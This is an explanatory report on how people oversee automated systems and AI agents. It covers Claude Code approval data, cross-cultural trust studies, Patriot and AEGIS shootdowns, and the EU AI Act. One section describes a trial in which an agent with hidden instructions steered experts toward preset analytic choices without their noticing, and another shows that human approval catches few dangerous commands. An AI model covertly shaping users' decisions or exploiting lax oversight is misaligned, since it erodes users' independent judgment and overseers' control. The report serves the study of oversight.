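An *AI agent* is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Its operator has to judge both what it says and what it does, often over many steps. Some of the best data on how people do this come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. Users can approve each action or let it act without asking, and they can interrupt it at any time.

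Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

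Part of the increase in interruptions follows from letting the agent act freely, since people who approve every step can refuse one and seldom need to interrupt. But this is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns when the agent acts freely and only 1% when they approve each step, assuming sessions have similar numbers of turns.

More interruptions do not necessarily mean better supervision. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% were because the agent was slow or doing too much. The technology site The Decoder concluded, less favourably, that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The data cannot show whether experienced users supervise better, because they do not show whether users stopped the agent at the right moments. People who found the agent unreliable may also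 have given up before becoming experienced.

The agent itself can help by asking questions, which is one way of expressing uncertainty. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Users who come to rely on these questions may assume all is well when the agent asks none, much as an operator can when an alarm stays quiet.

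Approving each of an agent's steps may protect people less than it seems to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company made automatic approval the default on several plans, with a program that screens the agent's actions (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

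A high approval rate does not necessarily mean that people are careless. If three commands in 100 were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 97. Detection rates are more informative. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), by the software company Unless, quotes an Anthropic announcement in which human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89%. Anthropic had a reason to publish a comparison that favoured its new default, but the low rate for human review suggests that many people were approving commands without judging them.

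People may judge well when they understand what they are approving. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) notes that users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Comparing a plan with what one wants is easier than judging a command, which requires knowing what the command will do to the computer.

### Experts who adopted an agent's preferences

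An agent can also influence an expert's plans and methods without making any mistake. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomised trial from October 2026 in which 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect analysed data with Claude Code. Their task was to advise a fictional farming cooperative whether to expand or end an advisory programme.

The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each, such as how to measure productivity. For each decision, a coin flip that the specialists did not know about determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

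The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This rate would be expected if the agent had settled 72% of the decisions and the specialists had made the rest independently. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, but the earlier choices had already shaped the results by then. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four methods predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

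When the specialists later justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory of what they had chosen does not explain these results.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not automation bias, and it may have been reasonable to save effort on choices that seemed equally good. The agent may also have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. But many analysts using the same model could reach the same conclusion and mistake this for independent agreement.

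IT之家 reports that neither experience nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. It says the researchers suggest having agents present the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, because specialists who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to change it when the agent disagreed than when it agreed.

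## National culture and public attitudes to AI

People also bring habits of trust from their own society to a new system. In 2026, pollsters found people in Asia and Latin America more positive about AI than people in Europe and North America. This does not establish that an airport screener in Singapore will follow a decision aid more readily than one in Chicago, but two theories of culture offer reasons to expect such differences. Researchers have looked for them among airline pilots and among students guiding simulated drones.

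### Two theories of culture

The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede compared countries using surveys of IBM employees from 1967 to 1973. Three of his dimensions matter here, as defined by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, in *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede’s Cultural Dimensions, and Big Five* (2016):

- *Power distance* is how far less powerful people accept and expect that power is unequal.
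- *Uncertainty avoidance* is how threatened people feel by uncertain or unknown situations.
- *Individualism* is high where people depend little on one another and low where they depend on one another a lot.

Each dimension could affect trust in machines. Where power distance is high, people may accept an aid because their employer or an expert has approved it. People who dislike uncertainty may welcome an aid that reduces it, but may avoid one they cannot predict. Individualists may trust a machine quickly, as they do strangers, or they may prefer their own judgment. Because the last two dimensions could either raise or lower trust, they can explain almost any result unless researchers predict a direction in advance.

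The second theory divides societies into dignity, face and honour cultures, according to what people's self-worth depends on. In *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020) consider it a better guide to behaviour than Hofstede's dimensions, which describe what people value, because it describes what they typically do.

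| Culture | Where it is common | What self-worth depends on | Prediction about automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Western Europe, North America | A person's own standards | Quick to trust |
| Face | East Asia | The opinion of others in a stable hierarchy | Accepts advice from an authoritative source without understanding its basis |
| Honour | Middle East, Latin America, Mediterranean countries | Both one's own opinion and that of others, which one must defend | Slow to trust, and needs more support before relying on a system |

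According to the theory of dignity, honour and face cultures, people in dignity cultures trust others until they have a reason not to, partly because effective laws protect them. In honour cultures, hierarchies are unstable and people have little faith in laws or institutions, so they guard against being taken advantage of. In face cultures, institutions monitor behaviour and punish rule-breakers, so people can cooperate without trusting each other. An operator from a face culture might therefore rely on an aid without trusting it much.

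Both theories are about relations between people, so applying them to machines is an extrapolation. Everett and colleagues found a moderate link between trust in people and trust in automation, which suggests that the extrapolation is reasonable but that much of the theories does not carry over to machines.

### Airline pilots in 12 countries

Pilots are well suited to studying the effects of national culture because they do the same job in the same few types of aircraft all over the world. In 1997, Paul Sherman, Robert Helmreich and Ashleigh Merritt published a survey in which 5,879 airline pilots from 12 countries rated how much they agreed with statements about flight-deck automation.

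Among pilots of automated aircraft, the gap between the countries with the highest and lowest agreement averaged 53 percentage points across 11 statements. Countries differed significantly on every statement, most of all on how much pilots liked automation and wanted more of it. The gap between countries was about four times the range across airlines within a country, and about six times the difference between pilots of automated and conventional aircraft.

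These ratios exaggerate the importance of nationality, because a range tends to widen as the number of groups increases. If any two countries typically differed only as much as the two types of aircraft did, the range across 12 countries would still be about 2.9 times the difference between the aircraft types. The sixfold ratio therefore means that countries differed about twice as much as types of aircraft. The ratio for airlines is inflated too, by an amount that depends on how many airlines there were in each country.

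Pilots' answers about automation still depended more on their nationality than on the aircraft they flew, even though their training was very similar. However, people in some countries are more likely to agree with survey statements of any kind, which would widen the differences between countries. The survey also doesn't show whether pilots from different countries used automation differently.

### Simulated drones in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

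Chien and colleagues measured the attitudes and behaviour of 120 university students in each of three countries, choosing the United States as a dignity culture, Taiwan as a face culture and Turkey as an honour culture. The students guided five simulated drones between targets, kept them from colliding with each other or entering danger zones, and looked for enemy targets to attack.

For the navigation task, each student had one of four versions of the system:

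- no help
- *highlighting*, which marked a predicted collision on the map and left the student to find a new route
- a *planner*, which offered to reroute the drone without showing the conflict or the new path
- both highlighting and the planner

About 30 students in each country used each version. They had 20 minutes of training, then did two 10-minute sessions, one with slow drones and one with fast ones. One alert in ten was false, but the system never missed a conflict, and the planner's routes always avoided the danger.

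Some effects appeared in all three countries. Students trusted the planner more when they could see the conflict it was responding to. They also accepted more of its proposals when the drones moved faster, although the extra workload did not change their trust.

Other results differed by country. Before the task, American students trusted automation most and Turkish students least. During the task, Americans and Taiwanese reported similar trust in the system and Turks reported less. With the planner alone, however, the Taiwanese accepted an average of 11.3 proposed routes, compared with 5.5 for the American and Turkish groups. When highlighting also showed the conflict, acceptance rose to 14.7 for the Taiwanese and 13.2 for the others, and the countries no longer differed significantly.

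Trust therefore predicted poorly which group would follow the planner. Americans trusted it about as much as the Taiwanese did but accepted about half as many routes, while Americans and Turks differed in trust but behaved similarly. This fits the prediction that people in face cultures can rely on a system without trusting it much.

Nine in ten alerts were correct, and accepting every proposal would have prevented all collisions between drones while adding only a few unnecessary detours. The Taiwanese students came closest to this best strategy, although Chien and colleagues describe their behaviour as automation bias. Testing them with an aid that was often wrong would have shown whether they accepted proposals indiscriminately. The Americans avoided about as many collisions as the Taiwanese, partly by adding more routes by hand.

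The researchers also report that trust predicted acceptance of the planner's proposals in Turkey (correlation 0.44) and the United States (0.27) but not in Taiwan (0.17). This contrast is weak because the three correlations do not differ by a statistically significant amount. The reported significance levels also imply that the researchers counted each student's two sessions as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. With 30 people, the United States correlation of 0.27 could easily arise by chance.

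### Differences between the students

Chien and colleagues acknowledge that their groups differed in more than culture, and that they cannot rule out these other differences as causes.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field of study | Information science | Business | Business |
| Average age | 19.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Women among the 120 students | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Hours a week at a computer | 25 | 31 | 18 |

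Computer experience is the most worrying difference. Turkish students had more collisions than the others even in the version with no help, where trust in an aid could not have affected the result, though the gap was only just significant. They may have found the simulation harder for reasons unrelated to honour, and less practice with computers could also make people warier of an automatic planner.

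With only one country for each type of culture, any other difference between Turkey and Taiwan could look like an effect of honour or face. The theory correctly predicted that Americans would have the most initial trust and Turks the least, but a random ordering of three countries would match that prediction one time in six. A stronger test would include several countries of each type.

The second half of the project has the same limits. *The effect of culture on trust in automation* (2018) reports results from the target-finding task, in which the team varied the workload and the reliability of an aid that helped students identify targets. Both changes had broadly consistent effects in the three countries, although initial trust differed and the effects varied somewhat. Most earlier experiments had used Western participants, so these results are useful evidence that basic findings about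 reliability and workload hold elsewhere. They also suggest that culture affects people's initial trust more than how they respond to a system's performance.

One strength of the project is its questionnaire, which Chien developed in English, Chinese and Turkish and tested, along with the simulation, with about 1,000 people (*The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, doctoral thesis, 2016). This reduces the risk that differences in trust only reflect differences in translation, a common problem in cross-country research.

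### Do cultural values explain the differences?

If culture affects trust through people's values, trust in automation should vary with how strongly people hold the relevant values. The 2016 paper tests this with the same 360 students, who also filled in questionnaires on Hofstede's dimensions and their personality.

The students' values did not match Hofstede's national scores, so a prediction of their trust based on those scores would have started from the wrong values. The American students had the highest uncertainty avoidance of the three groups, although the United States had the lowest in Hofstede's data. The Turkish students had the lowest power distance, although Turkey had the highest national score.

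The students' own values were only weakly related to their trust:

| Correlation with general trust in automation | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Individualism | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

None of the three cultural values predicted trust in Taiwan. The strongest correlation, 0.30 among the American students, accounts for only 9% of the variation in their trust. Across the whole sample, agreeableness predicted trust (0.21) about as well as any cultural value did.

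In the United States and Turkey, students who disliked uncertainty trusted automation more. Chien and colleagues suggest that people turn to automated help when they feel uncertain. That is plausible, but if these students had trusted automation less, a fear of unpredictable machines would have explained the result just as easily.

There is no comparable test of the theory of dignity, face and honour cultures. When the team ran these experiments, no validated questionnaire could measure how far a person holds to the norms of each culture, so the team used nationality as a proxy. Students in three countries differed, often in the predicted direction, but the experiments did not establish whether honour or face was the reason.

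### What people told pollsters about AI

Opinion polls cover many more countries than the experiments. In September 2026, two large polls, each covering 37 countries, seemed to conflict. The Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern about AI is especially widespread in high-income countries. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern, although worry is high in Western countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries.

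Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the pollsters asked different questions. Pew's report is largely about jobs, and people can expect AI to eliminate jobs while still liking it. Pew also asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The polling company Ipsos instead asks whether people agree with separate statements, so one person can agree both that AI products are beneficial and that they are worrying.

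Pew's question produces a more negative picture of attitudes to AI than Ipsos's questions do. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that, across 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that, in Ipsos's 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, 59% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% agreed that these products and services made them nervous.

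Small changes in wording can also affect poll results. In 2025, 31% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 44% told Pew that they trusted it to regulate AI effectively. But the polls used different samples, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

The regional pattern is more consistent. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely on average to be excited about AI and to see more benefits than drawbacks in it, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. Worldwide, nearly as many people are excited as nervous, and many are both.

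This pattern does not fit the cultural theory well. The United States, whose students showed the most trust in the drone experiment, is among the most worried countries. In a June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Latin America, which the theory classes as an honour culture, is among the most enthusiastic regions. Countries of the same type also differ widely. In Singapore, 81% trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 32% in Japan, although both would normally count as face cultures.

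These results do not refute the theory, because the poll questions did not cover whether people expect a particular system to work. A person who worries about unemployment or government may still expect a route planner to work. For the same reason, the polls are weak evidence of how operators in these countries treat their equipment.

### Income and exposure

Countries could differ in their attitudes to AI because of their wealth and experience of AI, even if their cultures were the same. For example, an office worker who thinks AI may take their job has a reason to dislike it in any culture. People in richer countries are more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026). In the United States, 71% expect this, the third-highest share of any country in the survey (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to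 shrink the job market*, 2026). In another poll, advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic, and fears for office and entry-level jobs were especially strong there (GZERO Media, 2026).

People in richer countries have also heard more about AI. Futurism reported that in Pew's 2025 survey, roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Some of the optimism in poorer countries may come from people who know little about AI and have not yet had a reason to worry.

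Income doesn't fully explain national differences in concern about AI. According to the Pew Research Center, 16% of adults in South Korea were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, compared with about half in Brazil, a much poorer country.

Attitudes have also changed faster than national culture plausibly could. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. In India, nervousness about AI products rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. News, new products and the job market are more likely causes of these shifts than changes in national culture.

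Comparisons of AI use between countries depend on whether the data cover employees or whole populations. A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries found that more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia regularly used AI at work, and their trust in it was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half of employees used it regularly and 40% to 48% trusted it. But Stanford HAI notes that in data on whole populations, people in richer countries use AI more.

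The two findings probably describe different people. The Melbourne survey was online, and its Nigerian participants were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. An office worker in Lagos may use AI every day while most of the country does not. The reported national differences remain after adjustment for age and education, but this cannot represent people who were never likely to take an online survey. Employees in these countries also reported more encouragement from their employers, so the workplace may explain part of the apparent national difference.

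### From a national average to one operator

Even an accurate national average can mislead when applied to individuals. Concern about AI is higher in richer countries, but educated, well-paid people are not the most worried within a country. Those most likely to be mainly concerned include women, older adults, and people who have less education or use the internet less. Similarly, Ipsos found that 70% of high-income workers had saved time with AI, compared with 54% of low-income workers.

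Hofstede warned against using national scores to describe individuals. Before the task in the drone experiment, average trust was 3.69 out of 5 among American students, 3.53 among Taiwanese and 3.33 among Turkish. But nationality accounted for only about 8% of the variation in students' scores, and the rest was between people in the same country. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Turkish student would trust automation more than a randomly chosen American student about 31% of the time.

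An employer who knew only two applicants' nationalities would therefore do somewhat better than chance at guessing which one trusted automation more. Asking the applicants, or watching them use the system for an hour, would work better. National polls also describe operators less well than they describe the public, because operators such as pilots and screeners have chosen their work, passed tests and learned particular procedures. The pilot survey suggests that training does not erase national differences in attitude, but the survey covers only one profession.

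People can trust a system about equally and still use it differently, as the Americans and Taiwanese did with the planner. Horowitz and Kahn's study in nine countries is one of the few that measure what people in different countries do with the same advice.

Chien and colleagues nevertheless suggest from their results that it might be unwise to introduce driverless cars without steering wheels in honour cultures. Data from 120 students at one Turkish university are weak support for this advice, since few of them probably had much in common with a commuter deciding whether to get into a car. A manufacturer could more safely take the result as a reason to test its system with users in a country before selling it there.

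Their evidence for changing the display is better. Showing students the conflict behind each proposal accounted for about three times as much of the variation in acceptance as nationality did. It also roughly tripled acceptance among the Turkish students, who started with the least trust. If operators can check the system's advice, designers may not need to know their culture.

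## Rules and habits of organisations and professions

Employers usually decide a system's default setting, how much training operators get and who may overrule the machine. Colleagues matter too, since they may think less of someone who uses AI. In air defence, the US Army and Navy have run similar systems in different ways, which shows how much an employer's rules can change the use of a machine.

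### Patriot and AEGIS

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down. Crews of either system can identify each radar contact themselves, let the computer identify threats but keep the decision to fire, or let the computer fire unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services have used these options.

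| | Patriot (Army) | AEGIS (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Crews can switch on separate automatic functions singly or together |
| Identifying a contact | Largely left to the computer | Several qualified sailors take part, even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Routine drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment can fail, and stress on the crew's responsibility |

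The Navy's training may not have made crews slower to fire. The manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty, but it also says that the crew must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. The manual dates from 1991, so it is uncertain evidence of what earlier crews learned.

Patriot's history gives a better comparison because the Army changed its rules for a single system. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) describes these changes, drawing on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. When it entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance to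 crews was not to use the automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews had to defend against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step, so they switched to automatic mode. The Army was pleased with the results. It then relied more on automatic mode while cutting crews' training and staffing them with less experienced people. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

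In an Army report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley had already described a prevailing culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment, staffing and training to the people who use a system.) Crews practised fixed routines, and the Army certified them as ready when they could carry these out. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes mistook one kind of object for another, but this information did not reach operators' training, so their mental model of Patriot left out how it fails.

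### The shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units fired on 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it, but nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft also performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

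When real threats are rare, many of even a very accurate system's alarms will be false. Suppose Patriot assessed each of the 41,000 flights once and mistook one in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. If there were 900 missiles instead of nine, with the same flights and error rate, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. A rule of trusting every alarm could be sensible for a crew in the second case but not in the first.

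Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. Accounts differ on how much the crew decided. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot was in automatic mode, while Kahn and colleagues say that a person confirmed the target in some of the incidents. Hawley says the crew had under ten seconds, but a British inquiry put it at about a minute. The crew had at least some chance to question the wrong classification if they had a minute, but hardly any if they had only a few seconds.

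The F/A-18 case was largely a mode error. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before each launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor's own sensor detected the F/A-18 instead. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot that the order would lead to a launch.

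The new safeguard failed because its designers had added a human check without changing the underlying mode. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because both crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The Army later taught crews to question Patriot's classifications and had them practise situations like those of 2003. It also tried replacing the two people in a van with a larger command team like the one on AEGIS ships. But training did not become much longer, and the Army kept moving people to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley reports that in a 2006 test of new software, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often.

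*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that such accounts put too much weight on crews and their training. The Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed Patriot's software in a fixed sequence, from requirements to design to testing, so operators could comment only when it was too late to change much. The known weakness in identifying friendly aircraft is good evidence for this, because better training would not have fixed it. But poor design does not explain why crews learned to trust the system without question. Hawley blames both design and training, and reports that the Army failed to pass on test results that could have helped crews even with the software's faults.

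### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the AEGIS cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as the opposite of the danger posed by the Patriot missile system. By their account, AEGIS identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew believed it was a military aircraft that was descending.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) does not support the first part of that account, because the crew had no correct identification to reject. AEGIS correctly showed the aircraft climbing and picked up its civilian identification signal, but the crew misjudged this data. In an endorsement of the report, William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that AEGIS was never meant to identify types of aircraft,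 which remained "a matter for human judgment".

The airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airfield that the military also used, and headed towards the ship while the crew were fighting Iranian gunboats. A sailor detected a military signal, probably from an aircraft still on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. The operator had to adjust the equipment's range by hand to keep questioning a moving aircraft. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else disputed the label.

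As the aircraft came closer, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending. The anti-air warfare officer passed this on to the captain without checking his own display, which would have shown it climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the colleagues whose reports he relied on. The captain relied on him. The captain decided to fire about seven minutes after the crew first detected the airliner.

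The investigators could not fully explain the false reports. They thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the petty officer to misperceive what was happening. However, according to *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history by Samuel Cox (2018), the ship's computer had changed the airliner's track number and given its old number to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about the old number, he received a correct report that the jet was descending.

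*Machine Failing* treats the change of number as possible but not certain, and also describes a problem with the display. AEGIS did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitudes during a battle. An engineer had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this, and Crowe recommended considering one after the accident.

It is also unclear how much the false reports affected the captain's decision. Crowe doubted that they settled it, since the aircraft was approaching and had not answered warnings, but General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal.

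According to Cox, the commander of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner, even though his ship had a less advanced radar. He did not pass this on, because he trusted the *Vincennes*, with AEGIS, to have a better picture than his.

The accident is therefore weak evidence that a preference for human decisions makes crews reject good automation. The more direct failures were a misattributed signal and several people relying on one another without checking. The captain had also moved his best anti-air officer to a seat beside him and put a less experienced officer in the vacant post. Crist thought this removed a check on the reports.

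### A second person and accountability

Employers often add a second person in the hope that one will catch what the other misses. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) by comparing two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss problems the automation had not signalled and to follow its wrong instructions despite contradictory information. Related experiments with professional pilots also found that automation bias persisted in crews.

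If two people each missed 40% of problems independently, both would miss the same problem only 16% of the time. But people who watch the same automation may miss the same things, and each may expect the other to be checking. On the *Vincennes*, three other members of the watch supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether the three had reached that view independently. A second person is more likely to help if they judge the evidence before hearing the first person's answer.

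Another approach is to make people answer for their decisions. In *Accountability and automation bias*, also from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students that they would have to justify different parts of their work. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not reduce these errors. Pressure to work fast may even lead people to check less, since checking takes time.

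Accountability had a less clear effect on professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights, and held some of them accountable for their performance. This made no significant difference, but pilots in either group who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

One explanation is that professional pilots already feel responsible for a flight, so an experimenter's instructions add little. But the link between feeling accountable and checking appeared only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. An employer therefore cannot assume that a new reporting rule would make people check more. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that had not been there, so asking people afterwards what they checked may be misleading.

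*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports another experiment, in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. Accountability may help most where an aid often errs and people have the means to check it. The officers on the *Vincennes* were accountable for their decisions, but this did not give them more time or a better display.

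### How colleagues judge people who use AI

Professional reputation is a less formal kind of accountability. A doctor may check an AI system's advice more carefully because colleagues will see the result. But the doctor may also avoid the system, or hide having used it, if colleagues see using it as a sign of weakness.

Haiyang Yang, Tinglong Dai and colleagues tested these judgments in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025). They had 276 clinicians read about a doctor who used no generative AI, used it as the main tool for making a decision, or used it to verify one. The clinicians rated the doctor's skill from 1 to 7.

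| How the doctor worked | Average rating of clinical skill |
|---|---|
| Without generative AI | 5.93 |
| With AI to verify a decision | 4.99 |
| With AI as the main decision tool | 3.79 |

The lowest rating may be partly reasonable, since a doctor who leaves the main decision to AI might lack the skill to make it alone. That doesn't explain as well why the doctor who used AI only as a check still lost almost a full point. The clinicians saw some value in AI for making decisions more accurate, so they seem to have judged the tool more favourably than the doctor who used it. However, they were rating a stranger from a short description, and might give AI use less weight when rating someone whose work they knew.

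The penalty also occurs outside medicine. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll reported four experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants expected colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent if they used AI, and people who judged AI users did rate them lower on such qualities. In a hiring task, managers who did not use AI were less likely to choose candidates who did, while managers who often used it tended to prefer them. The penalty may therefore shrink in a workplace as more people use AI, especially if managers do.

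These judgments give people a reason to hide their AI use, and Reif and colleagues found that participants who imagined using AI were less willing to tell their managers and colleagues about it. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, more than half of employees said they hid their use of AI at work. But some may have hidden it because they were breaking a company rule or wanted to avoid extra work, so the survey does not show how many did so for fear of seeming incompetent. There is less direct evidence that the penalty makes clinicians avoid AI altogether.

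Concealment also makes errors harder to catch. A doctor who doesn't know that a colleague's diagnosis came from a language model has no reason to look for the mistakes such models make. A hospital that wants staff to check AI advice therefore has reason to make recording AI use routine. Clinicians in the 2025 experiment viewed generative AI more favourably when an institution had customised it for its own use, which suggests that official approval reduces the stigma.

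### What the law asks of people who oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

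Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, covers more than high-risk systems. Since 2 February 2025, it has required organisations that provide or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff know enough about it, given their experience and the setting. Most duties for high-risk systems, including those on oversight, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It also proposed replacing the literacy duty on organisations with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy.

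The AI Act does not cover military use. The non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use. The training should help them understand what a system can and cannot do, judge when to use it, and reduce the risk of automation bias.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that merely putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch because the flight computer controls the aircraft more safely. The pilots remain responsible and watch the launch closely. A rule requiring a person to approve every action could make some tasks more dangerous and have little effect on a Patriot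 crew that approves whatever the system proposes.

### Does it help to warn people about automation bias?

Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed the automation's wrong instructions, but not how many problems they missed when it gave no alert. This only partly supports the assumption, in both the AI Act and the Declaration, that people can guard against a bias they know about.

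The difference makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to question. When the automation gives no alert, people have to keep looking for problems themselves, and knowing about the bias does not make that easier. The general who asked Hawley to study Patriot described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay alert in such conditions.

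The trial with doctors in Pakistan showed that general training in AI does not reliably protect people from wrong instructions, and the West Point study left the effect of such training uncertain. Hawley recommends that crews practise difficult cases until they learn when they can trust the system and when to look further. The Defense Science Board similarly wanted Patriot exercises to include surprises. Such practice teaches crews where the system makes errors as well as that a bias exists, but the Army's experience is not a controlled test of it.

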